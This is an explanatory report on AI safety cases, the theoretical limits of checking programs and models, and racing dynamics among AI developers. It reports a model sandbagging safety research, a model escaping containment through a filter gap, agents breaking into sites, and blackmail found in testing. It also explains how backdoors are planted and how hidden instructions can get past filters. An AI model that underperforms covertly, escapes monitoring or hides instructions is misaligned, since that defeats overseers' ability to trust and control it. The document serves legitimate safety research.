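Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating. But he describes Anthropic's process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by feel, and calls its risk assessments "ultimately a function of vibes". One of his examples is biology, where graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce some research plans without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for plans made with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that this doesn't cross Anthropic's next threshold, but wants the company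 to say what number would. He rejects Anthropic's decision on a separate threshold for automated AI research. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three.

### Who can judge a safety case?

A model's developer knows it best but also wants to release it. Anthropic asked METR to review the misalignment section of its August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report, so they could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it described, but not whether that evidence was right. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says the company's comments did not change its conclusions. METR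 has since gained much closer access to the company.

Human reviewers are scarce, so developers want AI to do some of the reviewing. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, but a reviewer from the same model family as the system it reviews may share the faults it is looking for.

In August, AI agents beat experienced researchers at fixing ten known faults, but the agents had a score to improve. Reviewing a safety case provides no such score, so people would still have to judge whether an AI's review was sound.

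An AI reviewer could also do poor work on purpose. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a finding that the model did worse on these tasks without disclosing it. Reviewing a safety case is similar to safety research, so a developer that relied on such a model could receive a weak review that looked thorough.

Barrett and colleagues question whether the person who signs the decision understands the safety case. A good safety case used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system, but that no longer follows when an AI can write a convincing one and managers are in a hurry. They propose that decision-makers make a separate case for their own understanding, by showing that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the argument, and by listing whatever they don't grasp. They worked through the method for a fictional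 robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, but they haven't yet tried the tests on real decision-makers. The idea is still sensible, because a company shouldn't rely on the third claim in the table if nobody there can explain why it holds.

### What testing can still do

Tests are much better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. A single failure can prove that a fault exists. AISI needed only 43 runs to find behaviour in Mythos 5 serious enough to prompt two investigations. Kutasov's team found blackmail in tests and then trained most of it away. Even though testing can't prove that a model is safe, a developer that skipped it would release models with faults it could have fixed.

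But a test of a dangerous capability can itself do harm, as UK AISI discovered. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, and redesigned the evaluations before resuming most of its work in the autumn. These precautions are necessary, but the more tightly testers confine a model, the less the test resembles real use and the easier it may be for the model to recognize that it is being tested.

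Interpretability may avoid part of this problem, because it provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Anthropic's 43 per cent figure is an early example, since it came from internal readings and didn't require suspicion to appear in the model's output. Interpretability tools also need testing, which researchers can do by deliberately training hidden faults into models and checking whether the tools find them. Even if the tools found the fault in all 30 such models, the 3/n rule would still allow a miss rate as high as one in ten, and a fault that arose by accident might look quite different inside the network. AISI says that other methods can't yet fully replace readable reasoning.

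Engineers in other industries reduce a risk, estimate what remains, and ask someone with the authority to accept it. They don't have to prove that nothing will go wrong. That standard is reasonable for many uses of AI today. A company that uses a model to summarize customer emails can live with errors in 0.3 per cent of summaries, and a thousand tests without an error can support a rate that low. Ordinary use then adds far more evidence than the tests did. With a billion uses a day, even an error that happens once in 100 million uses will turn up about ten times daily, and the developer can fix it if someone notices. A developer can't wait for an irreversible catastrophe to happen and then fix it, so the decision to accept that risk has to rest on the parts of the safety case that testing supports least.

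## Limits on what can be proved about AI systems

A test covers only the cases that somebody tries. No program can read the code of every other program and always tell whether it is safe, so developers can't replace testing with a universal checker. Some researchers conclude that nobody will ever be able to guarantee that advanced AI is safe. The main theorems behind this conclusion are well established, but they depend on assumptions that these researchers often ignore.

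### Why no checker works on every program

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker, HALTS(p, x), always correctly reported whether program p stops on input x. Someone could then write a program, CONTRARY, that takes the code of a program p and runs HALTS(p, p). If the answer is "stops", CONTRARY loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", it stops. Given its own code, CONTRARY does the opposite of what HALTS reports, so HALTS cannot always be correct.

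Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1951 to almost every question about what programs do. Let P be any program and x any input, and consider this two-line program:

```
run P on x, cut off from the outside world
open the safe
```

A program that runs another program, P, and then opens a safe will open it if and only if P stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program will ever open the safe could therefore always tell whether P stops, which Turing had proved impossible. The same argument works for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. If a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property, the step that opens the safe can be replaced with a program that has it. The combined program then has the property exactly when P stops. If the program that runs forever has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead.

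Rice's theorem assumes that the checker must handle every program, always answer and never be wrong, and that programs can use unlimited time and memory. It also applies only to properties of a program's behaviour. A checker can easily tell whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, because that is a property of its text.

It can be hard to tell whether even a very short program is safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not proved when the paper appeared in November 2026. Running the program for a million steps produced no violation, but a later step could still produce one. The paper proves that, for prohibitions in general, someone who watches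 for long enough will catch any program that breaks the rule, but no procedure can confirm that every compliant program obeys it. For a duty such as "every customer eventually gets an answer", no procedure can confirm every case of compliance, and none can confirm every breach.

### Proving one program safe

It is still possible under Rice's theorem to prove that a particular program is safe. For example, if a program that controls a safe contains no instruction that could open it, a reader can confirm that the program will never open it. Engineers have proved far more than this about the seL4 kernel. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), which applies similar limits to the outputs of language models, also distinguishes verifying one system from deciding for every program whether it is safe.

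A checker can also reject any program it can't prove safe. The eBPF verifier does this with add-on programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires each program to come with its own proof of safety.

A checker that never certifies an unsafe program also rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that such a checker can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. The checker can't issue that certificate, because the program would then open the safe, so the search never succeeds and the safe stays shut. The program's code is only slightly longer than the checker's.

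Refusing that program would do no harm, but refusing others might. For the policies that *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* covers, any guard that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many permitted outputs, which may or may not be useful. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million short random programs, about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Apart from programs whose status remained unresolved, running each program for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones, so hard cases were rare among random programs. A misaligned AI could write hard cases on purpose, but a checker that refuses everything it can't prove safe would reject those too.

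### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied Turing's result to AI. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. Their proof uses the two-line program above, with "harm humans" in place of "open the safe". No procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people, so no control strategy can meet their definition for every program.

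To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any program on any input and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. Apart from its limited memory, an ordinary laptop also meets the first assumption, yet people can predict what it will do when it runs a payroll program. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* similarly argues from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably, but a machine that could run unpredictable programs doesn't have to run them.

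The definition of containment also requires the control strategy to allow every harmless action, so a strategy that blocked anything doubtful would fail the definition even if it kept people safe. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence confined like this might lose much of its value. They also argue that formal verification can't help, because it works only for highly restricted programs and a superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world. A world model on that scale is a serious obstacle, but it is a practical one that their theorem doesn't address.

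In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but they stress that this limit concerns arbitrary systems. Developers could start with a few components and operations that they have proved aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. This would produce an infinite family of AI systems that are guaranteed to be aligned.

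Melo and colleagues also want every AI to stop after a limited number of steps. A neural network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, so in principle someone could try every input and check every output. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, and for a text of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, that number has more than 2,400 digits. A method that takes less computation is to run a judge program on each output and replace any that it rejects with a harmless one. Every output of the combined system then passes the judge, but they acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge, which is the same specification problem that arises in proofs of safety.

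An AI agent runs a neural network repeatedly, so the agent may never stop even though each run does. In their preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues propose a counter that shuts the agent down after a set number of steps. They acknowledge that guaranteeing the agent will stop makes it possible to decide whether it is aligned but doesn't make it aligned, so the word "resolve" in the paper's later title is too strong. An agent could also do a great deal of damage before reaching the step limit.

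A time limit doesn't make checking quick either. Suppose programs may run for at most T steps. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that runs the checker on its own code, opens the safe if the checker approves, and does nothing otherwise. If the verdict arrives with time to spare, it is wrong. A checker that is right about every program must therefore sometimes take at least about

T / c

steps, where c is a constant that depends on the checker. In the worst case, it can't be much faster than running the program in a sandbox and stopping it if it reaches for the safe. Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers. The only one that judged its own adversary correctly at every time limit was the one that simulated the program for the whole period.

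### When the system changes itself

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that Melo and colleagues have shifted the problem without solving it. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle, but no procedure can certify a safety property across all possible finite systems. He argues that a general AI needs a guarantee covering all of these systems because it may rewrite itself into any of them.

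His main theorem concerns a rule for self-modification, which takes one program and produces the next. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its safety status will stay the same after the change. Developers could choose a rule that never does this, for instance by allowing a change only if it comes with a proof that the new program is still safe. Such a system would have to reject some safe improvements because their safety couldn't be proved, but it could still modify itself.

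The theorem also assumes that a program that never produces any output is unsafe. This assumption fits a requirement to answer, but a silent program obeys a rule such as "never open the safe", so the theorem as stated doesn't cover plain prohibitions. Gumbau Mezquita says that his results don't imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) examines which rules people can enforce on AI agents. It proves that no procedure can tell, for every possible policy, even whether the policy ever forbids anything. But it identifies a restricted policy language for which such analysis is possible. The language can still express useful rules, such as requiring an agent to authenticate before it gains access, limiting what it sends to each recipient, and forbidding it to send anything after someone has revoked its permission.

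*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves that an agent can't reach a state that breaks its fixed safety rules. The proof assumes that every action passes through a monitor, that the AI can't read or alter the monitor, and that the system translates plain-language intentions faithfully into formal ones. The paper acknowledges that this translation is an open research problem. Engineers can also get the first assumption wrong, as Anthropic did when a misconfiguration gave its models internet access during security tests.

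### Flaws that no efficient test can find

Turing's and Rice's results apply to a checker that has unlimited time but must judge every program. Cryptographers have studied a narrower and more practical case, in which a customer receives one trained model and wants to know whether the company that trained it has hidden a flaw. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. It could then charge rejected applicants to tell them which tiny change to the requested amount would guarantee approval.

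They prove two main results, both of which assume that the inspector can use only efficient methods, meaning those whose running time doesn't become impractically long as the problem grows.

- **The inspector can only query the model.** If unforgeable digital signatures exist, a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, and an inspector without the key can't find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.
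- **The inspector has all the parameters and training data.** For two simple kinds of network, with at most one hidden layer, the inspector still can't tell a model with a backdoor from an honest one. This assumes that certain problems about lattices, or about finding a hidden pattern in random data, are hard.

These results limit what anyone can certify about a finished model. Suppose an honest training method produces classifiers that no small change to an input can fool. If a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor in that method, a small change to any input could fool the resulting classifier, and no efficient inspection could distinguish it from an honestly trained one.

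The trainer in these proofs plants the flaw deliberately. The proofs give no reason to think that ordinary training produces undetectable flaws by accident, and the stronger result didn't cover modern deep networks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, have extended it to some of them. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, the later layers must roughly preserve differences between inputs, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The total variation distance between honest and altered models is then at most about

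√(m/n)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, this is 0.1, and even an inspector with unlimited computing power could identify the altered model only about 55 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. The key lets its holder make a different input that gets almost the same output as the original. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such a pair. Bogdanov and colleagues add that earlier researchers had extended hidden backdoors to language models, but with methods that are far from practical.

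Customers can guard against a flaw without finding it by supplying the random numbers used in training and requiring a proof that the company followed an agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this is expensive and works less well when the customer is also paying for the company's expertise, because then there is no agreed procedure to check.

Goldwasser and three colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. The idea is easiest to see with a linear function f, for which

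f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Suppose a model computes f correctly except on one input in 1,000, and an attacker chooses x from those bad inputs. The customer picks r at random and queries the model at x + r and at r. Each query taken alone is random, so the chance that either hits a bad input is at most two in 1,000, whatever x the attacker chose. The method works only if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, and nobody has shown that this is true of the questions people ask chatbots.

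Attackers who can only tamper with training data are in a weaker position. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves this for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the attacker's training procedure can teach the model which inputs set off the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to learn which inputs those are. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theorem. The result doesn't cover a trainer who edits the parameters directly or tampers with the random numbers, as in the 2022 paper. The defender also has to obtain examples that set off the backdoor, which may be hard if they are rare.

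### Filters outside the model

Goldwasser, who helped found the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, also co-wrote *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), which examines the filters that companies put around their models to read each prompt and decide whether to pass it on. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but take a long time to solve, even with many computers. If they do, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. For example, if an instruction is hidden in a puzzle that takes a minute to solve, the model can solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that has only one second can't tell that the instruction is there.

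A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. For any model, there is a second model whose answers are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This is true even of filters that run for longer than the model. But the theorem shows only that some such model and standard exist. Ball and colleagues note that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognize, as it may be in an explicit recipe for a bomb, and much harder for something like a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers.

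"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" concludes that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals", but it proves only that filters fail for some models. The paper acknowledges that the models in its proofs behave in a contrived way. Still, the theorems mean that a company can't rely on a filter merely because it worked on a different model, and that a filter much weaker than the model it guards may miss content the model can interpret.

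Ball and colleagues also criticize Bengio's plan to use a non-agentic AI as a guardrail. If the guardrail is trustworthy and has to be as intelligent as the AI it watches, they ask, why not use it for everything? One answer is that the guardrail might be trustworthy because it doesn't act, in which case anyone who wanted an agent would still need both AIs.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

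Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, make a claim about AI systems themselves, that none can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. They define the terms strictly:

- A system is **accurate** if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
- People **trust** a system if they assume that it is accurate.
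- A system has **human-level reasoning** if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof resembles Turing's. Let A be an AI that checks whether programs stop, and let G be a program that runs A on G's own code. If A answers "stops", G loops forever, and otherwise G stops. An accurate A can't answer "stops", because G would then loop forever, so G stops. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and prove that G stops, but A has to decline to answer, so by definition it lacks human-level reasoning. The same argument works when A checks programs for harmful behaviour, provided that running A doesn't cause harm. Training a new version of A to handle G doesn't help, because the same method produces another program that the new version can't handle.

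Much of the result depends on the definition of trust. People prove that G stops by assuming that A is accurate, but A isn't allowed to use that assumption. A could work out that G stops if A is accurate, but that conditional answer doesn't count. Humans face similar puzzles. Suppose Alice never says anything false, and a friend writes, "Alice will never say that this sentence is true." Alice can't say that the sentence is true without making it false, but her friend can see that it is true. This doesn't mean that Alice reasons less well than her friend.

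The definition of human-level reasoning matters just as much, because a system that leaves one puzzle unsolved doesn't meet it. An AI that cured every disease but declined to answer about G wouldn't qualify. The demand for perfect accuracy matters less. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that states probabilities and only has to be within 25 percentage points of the truth. If that system always finishes its calculations, there is still a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent, but about which the system always declines to answer. They say that their results concern the worst case and don't rule out all three properties under looser definitions.

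### Universal checkers and safe designs

Most of these results rule out a checker that works in every case, and the cryptographic ones rule out some ways of inspecting or filtering a model whose trainer may be dishonest. None of them rules out safe design, which would require proving that every system able to do some useful task can also cause unacceptable harm, however people build it.

| Result | What it rules out | What remains possible |
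|---|---|---|
| Rice; Alfonseca and colleagues | A checker that is right about every program and always answers | Proofs about particular programs, and checkers that refuse doubtful ones |
| Pérez-Acle, with a time limit | An always-correct checker that is much faster than running the program | Running the program in a sandbox |
| Gumbau Mezquita | Predicting for every program whether a risky kind of self-modification will preserve certain properties | Allowing only changes that come with a proof |
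| Goldwasser and colleagues; Bogdanov and colleagues | Detecting every planted flaw by efficiently inspecting the finished model | Supervised training, and sometimes removing flaws unseen |
| Ball and colleagues | A fast prompt filter that works for every model | Filters for particular models, and safety measures inside the model |
| Panigrahy and Sharan | A system that meets all three of their definitions | An accurate system that declines some questions |

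Panigrahy and Sharan come closest to ruling out a design, but an AI that never makes a false claim and sometimes declines to answer could still be safe and very useful. The lack of an adequate world model and specification is a much bigger obstacle to proving that an AI is safe than these theorems are.

The cryptographic results matter most when the developer may be dishonest. An inspector who sees only the finished model could miss a flaw the developer planted, however good the inspector's tools are. To rule that out, someone independent of the developer would have to supervise the training.

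## Will competing developers pay for safety without an agreement?

Most ways of making AI safer, such as supervising a training run, cost money and slow the work down. LessWrong's *Alignment tax* describes two extremes of this burden, known as the alignment tax. At one extreme there is no tax, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unsafe system. At the other, making a system safe destroys all its usefulness, so people have to choose between unsafe AI and no AI. The real tax is probably somewhere in between.

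OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that one safety measure, the company's new monitoring, adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI can do about 17 per cent less of this work. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down*, calls this "a substantial compute tax", though he notes that the figure doesn't apply to everything OpenAI runs internally. If monitored work made up half of all the company's work, its total capacity would fall by about 9 per cent.

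Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on language models at OpenAI, distinguishes two responses to the extra burden of aligning AI, according to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*. Researchers can reduce the burden, either by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by finding ways to align the kinds developers already use. Kutasov's team at Anthropic reduced it by finding a small set of training data that worked as well as a far larger one. The other response is to get developers to accept the burden, by persuading them individually or by helping them coordinate so that they all accept it.

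### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI without coordinating. Each team has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is x − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

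A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. It can also cut its own safety to just below s − D and win the race itself, which is worth almost s − D. It will hold back only if

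s − D ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to

s ≤ D/e

If the leader's safety were any higher than D/e, its lead divided by enmity, the other team would overtake it. (If D/e is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe and still stay ahead.) With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5.

This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. With enmity at 0.4, the leader expects 0.5 and the second team 0.3. Both would do better if they both adopted complete safety, because the leader would still win and get 1, and the second team would get 0.6. But the second team could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and get almost 0.8 instead. Both teams want an agreement on complete safety, but the second would break it unless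 someone enforced it.

In the paper, every unit of safety costs one unit of score. The following extension, which is not in the paper, lets the cost vary. If safety costs c units of score per unit, a team's score is x − cs, and the second team has to cut its safety to D/c below the leader's in order to win. The limit becomes

s ≤ D/(c × e)

Engineering lowers c and politics lowers e. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

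| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Safety costs 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

In this example, neither response is enough alone, but together they allow complete safety. Neither helps if the teams are exactly level, because D is then zero and so is the safety they can maintain. Unless safety requires no sacrifice or the teams don't care who wins, level teams therefore need a rule that binds them both.

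### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk before anyone knows who is ahead. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. If no team knows any capability, even its own, then with n teams the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. The table gives results from their formulas with μ set to 2.

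| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. But more teams can make a disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

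In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about their positions. A team that cuts corners without knowing its position is certain to give up some safety, and has only a small chance that the cut will decide the race. Two teams that know they are almost level can see that a small cut will decide it. However, when enmity is low and skill matters little, telling every team all the teams' capabilities can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

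This complicates the case for making AI companies more open, but the model covers information about capability, not safety. A company could let outsiders examine its precautions without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough. The paper also warns that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

### What the model leaves out

Readers who discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong pointed out that an AI may need some safety to work at all. An agent that deletes its customer's files is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so developers have to pay for that much safety anyway. One reader also suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

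Another questionable assumption, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, is that a disaster hurts every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race in which careful developers pay for safety and move more slowly, while careless ones move faster but bear the risk of an accident themselves. Real accidents can be of either kind. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the investigations and much of the embarrassment fell on OpenAI, so it had a selfish reason to tighten its security. But an AI that escaped everyone's control would harm its developer's competitors just as much as the developer.

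The size of the disaster also matters, because enmity is the loss a team suffers if its rival succeeds divided by the loss it suffers in a disaster. An executive who thought a disaster 50 times as bad as losing the race would have an enmity of 0.02, and a lead of 0.02 would then be enough for complete safety. The model therefore predicts that the heads of AI companies would hardly race if they believed that AI might kill everyone and stood to lose only money and prestige to a competitor.

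Developers might race anyway because they think a rival's victory would be close to a disaster. Amodei argues, for example, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that players also race when the winner's advantage is big enough, however large the catastrophe would be. A developer that expects a rival to go ahead regardless faces the same danger whether or not it waits, so a worse catastrophe gives it no more reason to hold back. The disagreement is therefore about whether one developer's restraint changes what the others do.

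Governments have the same choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticizes the view that a country, usually the United States, should try above all to be first to build artificial general intelligence, by avoiding rules that slow its own companies and trying to slow everyone else's. The paper argues that racing has severe problems even if a country cares only about itself. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence instead.

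President Trump disagrees. In September 2026 he ruled out "putting on brakes" and said the United States was leading China "by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In the model, though, a big lead is what allows the leader to take safety precautions.

### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its training, though no law or agreement required it to. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level its safety policy calls "Critical". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the policy had committed the company to pausing development at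 that point.

That summer OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total in dollars or days, and the only part it quantified was the 20 per cent for monitoring.

The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?* listed the commercial reasons to carry on: an upcoming share listing, intense competition from Anthropic, and Chinese and open-weight rivals close behind. Computing power was also short. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because existing customers were using Astra so heavily. Chips that monitor a model in the laboratory can't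 serve paying customers at the same time, so safety also cost OpenAI some sales.

The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in a network filter and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

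OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It said it would resume after checking its repairs and attacking its own defences again. It also abandoned the run that had produced the escape and planned to start over with more alignment training. The company expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops, Condon reports. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to other developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. The pause therefore delayed OpenAI's research but did not cut off its income.

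These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the race model, since OpenAI slowed down in a close race while its main rival was still releasing products. But OpenAI acted after its own systems had failed, when it also had selfish reasons to act, and it released Astra about a month after the "Critical" finding. The evidence shows that a developer will give up weeks of work and some of its computing power, but a year-long pause would be a much harder test.

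Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*. In September he told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors.

### Did Anthropic slow down too?

At first it looked like OpenAI had slowed down alone. Anthropic had just published its 186-page risk report and said that its most capable models didn't need a pause as long as it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a "script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company. Heath suggested that Anthropic's alignment work might be further ahead, its models might be less capable, or it might have seen warning signs it had not discussed.

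Two weeks later Anthropic revealed that it had paused training too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed in July. According to 北京商报, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability. A company that pauses in secret gives its rivals no reason to do the same, and outsiders who knew of only one pause spent part of August discussing why Anthropic had not paused.

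Anthropic went further in November, this time publicly, by postponing the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and that no security incident had prompted it (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). That makes the delay better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses.

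Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require at least 60. If a new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait sets a company back 7 days and a 60-day wait sets it back 30. Anthropic is therefore willing to accept on its own about a quarter of the delay it would like all developers to accept. This is roughly what the race model predicts for a developer that cares about safety but has competitors close behind.

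### The Race to the Top

Amodei's Race to the Top is a theory of how one company's restraint can spread. The company publishes safety methods for others to use and adopts responsible practices that attract good staff and customers. Competitors copy those practices to avoid losing out. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

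The extended race model can include this. If every unit of safety brings back b units of score through better recruits and more customers, the net cost is c − b, and the leader can afford safety of

D/((c − b) × e)

With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 1 and a cost (c) of 1, setting b to 0.5 doubles the level of safety a developer can sustain, from 0.2 to 0.4. If b is as large as c, safety offsets its own cost and developers don't need an agreement.

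Amodei offers no measurement of b, and he has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic improves its competitors. Some events fit his theory. Anthropic gave outside evaluators employee-like access in October 2026, and OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors a month later. But the White House had also recommended the practice in an accord on superintelligence, so competition for staff may not be the reason.

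The mechanism also rewards only precautions that people can see. A job candidate can find out whether a company publishes risk reports, but not whether a classifier is running on a contractor's platform. Anthropic's biology filters were off on contractors' platforms for almost a year, and recruits and customers could not have penalized the company for it because Anthropic itself had not noticed.

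Amodei also acknowledges that the Race to the Top works best for the company in front, because others pay more attention to it, but that staying in front speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. It is hard to judge whether these sacrifices outweigh the acceleration, because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

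### Promises to stop alone

Companies' written policies also indicate what they will give up for safety. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to make them safe. OpenAI's first policy, published that December, allowed further development only if a model's risk after safeguards was no higher than "high", the level below "critical". Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment if safeguards weren't ready in time.

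The companies later made these promises depend more on what their competitors did:

| Company | Change | New condition |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | It no longer promises to stop whatever others do, but would delay development if it were in the lead and saw a significant risk of catastrophe |

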